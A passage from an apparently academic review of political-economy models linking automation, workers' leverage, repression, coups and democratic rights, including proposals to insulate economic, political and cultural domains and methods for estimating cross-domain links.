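Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, do connect the economy to the state. In their model, workers can revolt, and a successful revolt takes all capital from its owners. The probability that the government survives is

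(1/β) × (labour's share of income ÷ capital's share of income)

where β now measures how rewarding a successful revolt is. Automation reduces labour's share and so makes a revolt more likely to succeed. A single company ignores this danger because its own machines hardly affect it, but a government acting for all capital owners does not. How much automation it allows depends on its other options:

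| What the government can do | Automation compared with an unregulated market |
|---|---|
| Only limit automation | Less, at the level where total wages are highest |
| Limit automation and redistribute income | Less, but more than with limits alone |
| Limit automation and repress workers | More |

In the first case, the loop between the economy and the state is stabilising because the danger of revolt makes the government restrain automation. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of the Roman emperor Vespasian, who rewarded an engineer for inventing a cheap way to move columns but refused to use it so that the poor could still earn a living. In the last case, the loop reinforces itself. Repression makes further automation safe for capital owners, and further automation makes redistribution, the alternative to repression, more expensive.

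As capital accumulates, a government that began by redistributing may therefore switch to repression. In the long run it does so if

β > v ÷ [4(1 − q)(1 − R)]

Here v is the value to workers of a unit of public spending, q is the probability that a revolt succeeds despite repression, and R is the share of output that repression costs. In one of the paper's illustrations, v is 4, q is 0.05, R is 0.65 and β is 3.25. The right-hand side is then 3.01, so the government eventually represses. If R were 0.70, the right-hand side would be 3.51, and redistribution would continue until a revolt succeeded.

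A small change in one number thus reverses the outcome, but both values of R are far too high to be realistic. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only threats of revolt that redistribution cannot fully remove, which in the long run means β above v/2. Within that range, redistribution can last only if (1 − q)(1 − R) is below one half, so repression must cost nearly half of output or more. This is because redistribution eventually takes half of capital owners' income, and almost any repression would cost them less.

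The result is different if the link is weaker. Suppose the economy is fully automated and v is still 4, but β is only 0.4. In the same equations, a 10% tax removes the danger of revolt and leaves capital owners with 90% of output. Repression that costs 20% of output leaves them with an expected 76%, so they prefer to redistribute. If there were no threat of revolt, they would have no reason to redistribute or repress. In this model, then, people receive something from the government only if they are dangerous enough to be worth paying but not so dangerous that repression is cheaper.

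The model also covers democracies. Once capital is large enough, capital owners back a coup if the tax rate exceeds 1 − (1 − q)(1 − R). With R at 0.2 and q at 0.05, this threshold is 24%. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper, which would lower the threshold. But they assume that voters always choose the highest possible tax and that capital owners can organise a coup whenever they would gain from one.

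This model is the best formal support for a cascade from the economy to politics, though the cascade differs from the one in the standard tipping model. A government that represses above a certain level of capital returns to redistribution as soon as capital falls below it, so there is no hysteresis. The model contains no route back to democracy after a coup. It also omits culture and strikes, and workers' only leverage is the threat of revolt. Actual government responses have varied more than those in the model. When miners resisted job losses, the Mexican state turned to repression, but the American authorities answered the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 with new forms of compensation.

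The state's influence on the economy depends on who governs. *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) compares a democracy with a system in which votes are proportional to wealth. If wealth is more concentrated than labour, the democracy chooses less automation than a competitive market would, while the wealth-based system may choose too much. Both deviations grow as wealth becomes more concentrated. The link from the state to the economy may therefore change sign when political rights are lost, so a model that fixes the sign would leave out part of the danger.

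### How other models choose their links

Other recent models also depend on which feedbacks their builders included. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), which proposes a measure of welfare under automation, acknowledges that it leaves out political instability, which could restrain automation as inequality grows. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) links five features of a society, though it is not about AI. It fixes the sign of every link in advance, so that resilience and legitimacy dampen instability while complexity and pressure increase it. The model can show what these signs imply, but its results are not evidence that the signs are correct.

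In models of human thinking and AI, changing a link can even change the kind of outcome. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) finds repeating cycles only if AI makes accumulated knowledge harm fresh reasoning instead of supporting it. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds two stable outcomes only when the diversity of AI output is below a critical value. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) links human cognition, data quality and AI capability. Depending on the balance of feedbacks, all three improve, all three settle, or human cognition and data quality decline while AI capability levels off and AI output becomes less diverse.

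*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) models how controversies over AI lower public trust in the institutions that use it, and how the level of trust affects later controversy. In the model, a scandal changes the level of trust but does not move the system into a different regime. Only a change in the system's design, such as how strongly trust and controversy affect each other, can make it unstable. If trust in government works this way, a shock from the labour market could badly damage that trust without tipping it.

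### Insulating the domains from one another

Sahoo proposes countering cascades by insulating the domains with "firewalls", such as limits on financial flows between domains, restrictions on corporate political speech, and self-governing cultural institutions free of economic and political pressure. The simulation cannot test this proposal because it contains no links between domains. It includes firewalls only as part of a package with protected budgets for prevention, decisions reserved for human deliberation, and forums for debating values.

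The standard tipping model can at least show when insulation would help. Suppose that labour's leverage affects political rights through a plain link with a strength of 0.1, and that a firewall could remove that link completely:

| Other pressure on political rights | Link intact, workers keep leverage | Link intact, workers lose leverage | Link cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Rights survive | Rights survive | Rights survive |
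| 0.30 | Rights survive | Rights end | Rights survive |
| 0.42 | Rights survive | Rights end | Rights end |

At a pressure of 0.30, the firewall saves political rights if workers lose their leverage, but at 0.42 it ends rights that their leverage would have protected. With an offset link, an intact driver gives no protection, so cutting a destabilising link never does harm. Whether insulation is safe therefore depends on whether workers' leverage protects rights today, which nobody has measured. Stabilising links are another reason for caution, as Rosser and colleagues found when they deleted the one that protects Greenland.

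Limits on corporate political spending raise the same problem. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that lobbying and campaign contributions might prevent a coup, for example by making redistribution less costly to capital owners. If a company would gain from a coup only at tax rates above 24%, lobbying the rate down from 30% to 20% removes that gain. But democracy then survives by giving capital owners much of what they would have taken by force. The possible effect on coups is a reason to watch for side effects of spending limits, but a weak argument for unlimited lobbying.

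The details of a limit matter more than the general idea of separation. A ban on political spending by all organisations would also stop unions from spending money to bring workers to the polls, while a ban on corporate spending alone would not. Cultural institutions need protection from pressure by owners and ministers, but they should keep their own influence, because a newspaper that cannot affect politics cannot expose a government that breaks the law. Independence also requires income, and a broadcaster that gives up both advertising and public money may not survive.

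Some links are worth keeping even though they carry risks. The state influences the economy through taxes and labour law, and democratic governments would need both to slow automation or share its gains. Capital controls, another such link, would give the government more power over companies, an example of the burden shifting that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

### How researchers could estimate the links

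A survey of experts would be the quickest way to quantify the links. It would have to define each event precisely, for example as a country's elections scoring below a set threshold on a democracy index. As in the climate survey, experts would estimate the probability of each event, here within 20 years, with and without another event having occurred. Each of the six links between domains would need one such comparison, and three more comparisons would cover the cases in which two domains tip and affect the third. The method of Bara and colleagues could then convert the resulting probability factors into long-run risks.

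The wording of the questions would matter a great deal, because experts who learn that workers have lost their leverage will also infer that AI has advanced quickly. Suppose that fast and slow progress in AI are equally likely. With fast progress, workers have an 80% chance of losing their leverage and free elections have a 30% chance of ending. With slow progress, the chances are 20% and 10%. Even if neither event affects the other, learning that workers have lost their leverage raises the probability that elections end from 20% to 26%, a factor of 1.3. Kriegler and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about climate events at a given level of warming. A social survey should likewise specify the level of AI capability, and ask separately about a loss of leverage caused by something other than AI, such as a ban on strikes.

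Panel data, which follow many countries over many years, would show whether changes in one domain tend to precede changes in another. *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (2026) takes a related approach, inferring equations for several interacting social and economic systems from data. The results suggest that innovation and well-being may reinforce each other, but that social stress can weaken this loop by reducing productive capacity. Researchers could apply the same approach to strikes, wages, political rights and the independence of the press. However, few countries in such data have gone through a collapse, so the estimates would mostly describe how domains interact while they are intact. A common driver could also produce the same pattern in domains that do not affect each other.

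Natural experiments deal better with common drivers, because they change one domain for reasons unrelated to the others. The right-to-work laws come close to this for the link from labour to elections. To study corporate money, researchers could use the US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which ended state bans on independent political spending by companies. Only some states had such bans, so comparing later labour laws in states with and without them would show what happened when a firewall of the kind Sahoo proposes was removed. To study the loss of skills, Park and colleagues propose randomised trials that vary people's access to AI. If researchers also recorded whether participants became less willing to challenge an employer or an official, they could begin to measure a link between skills and political influence.
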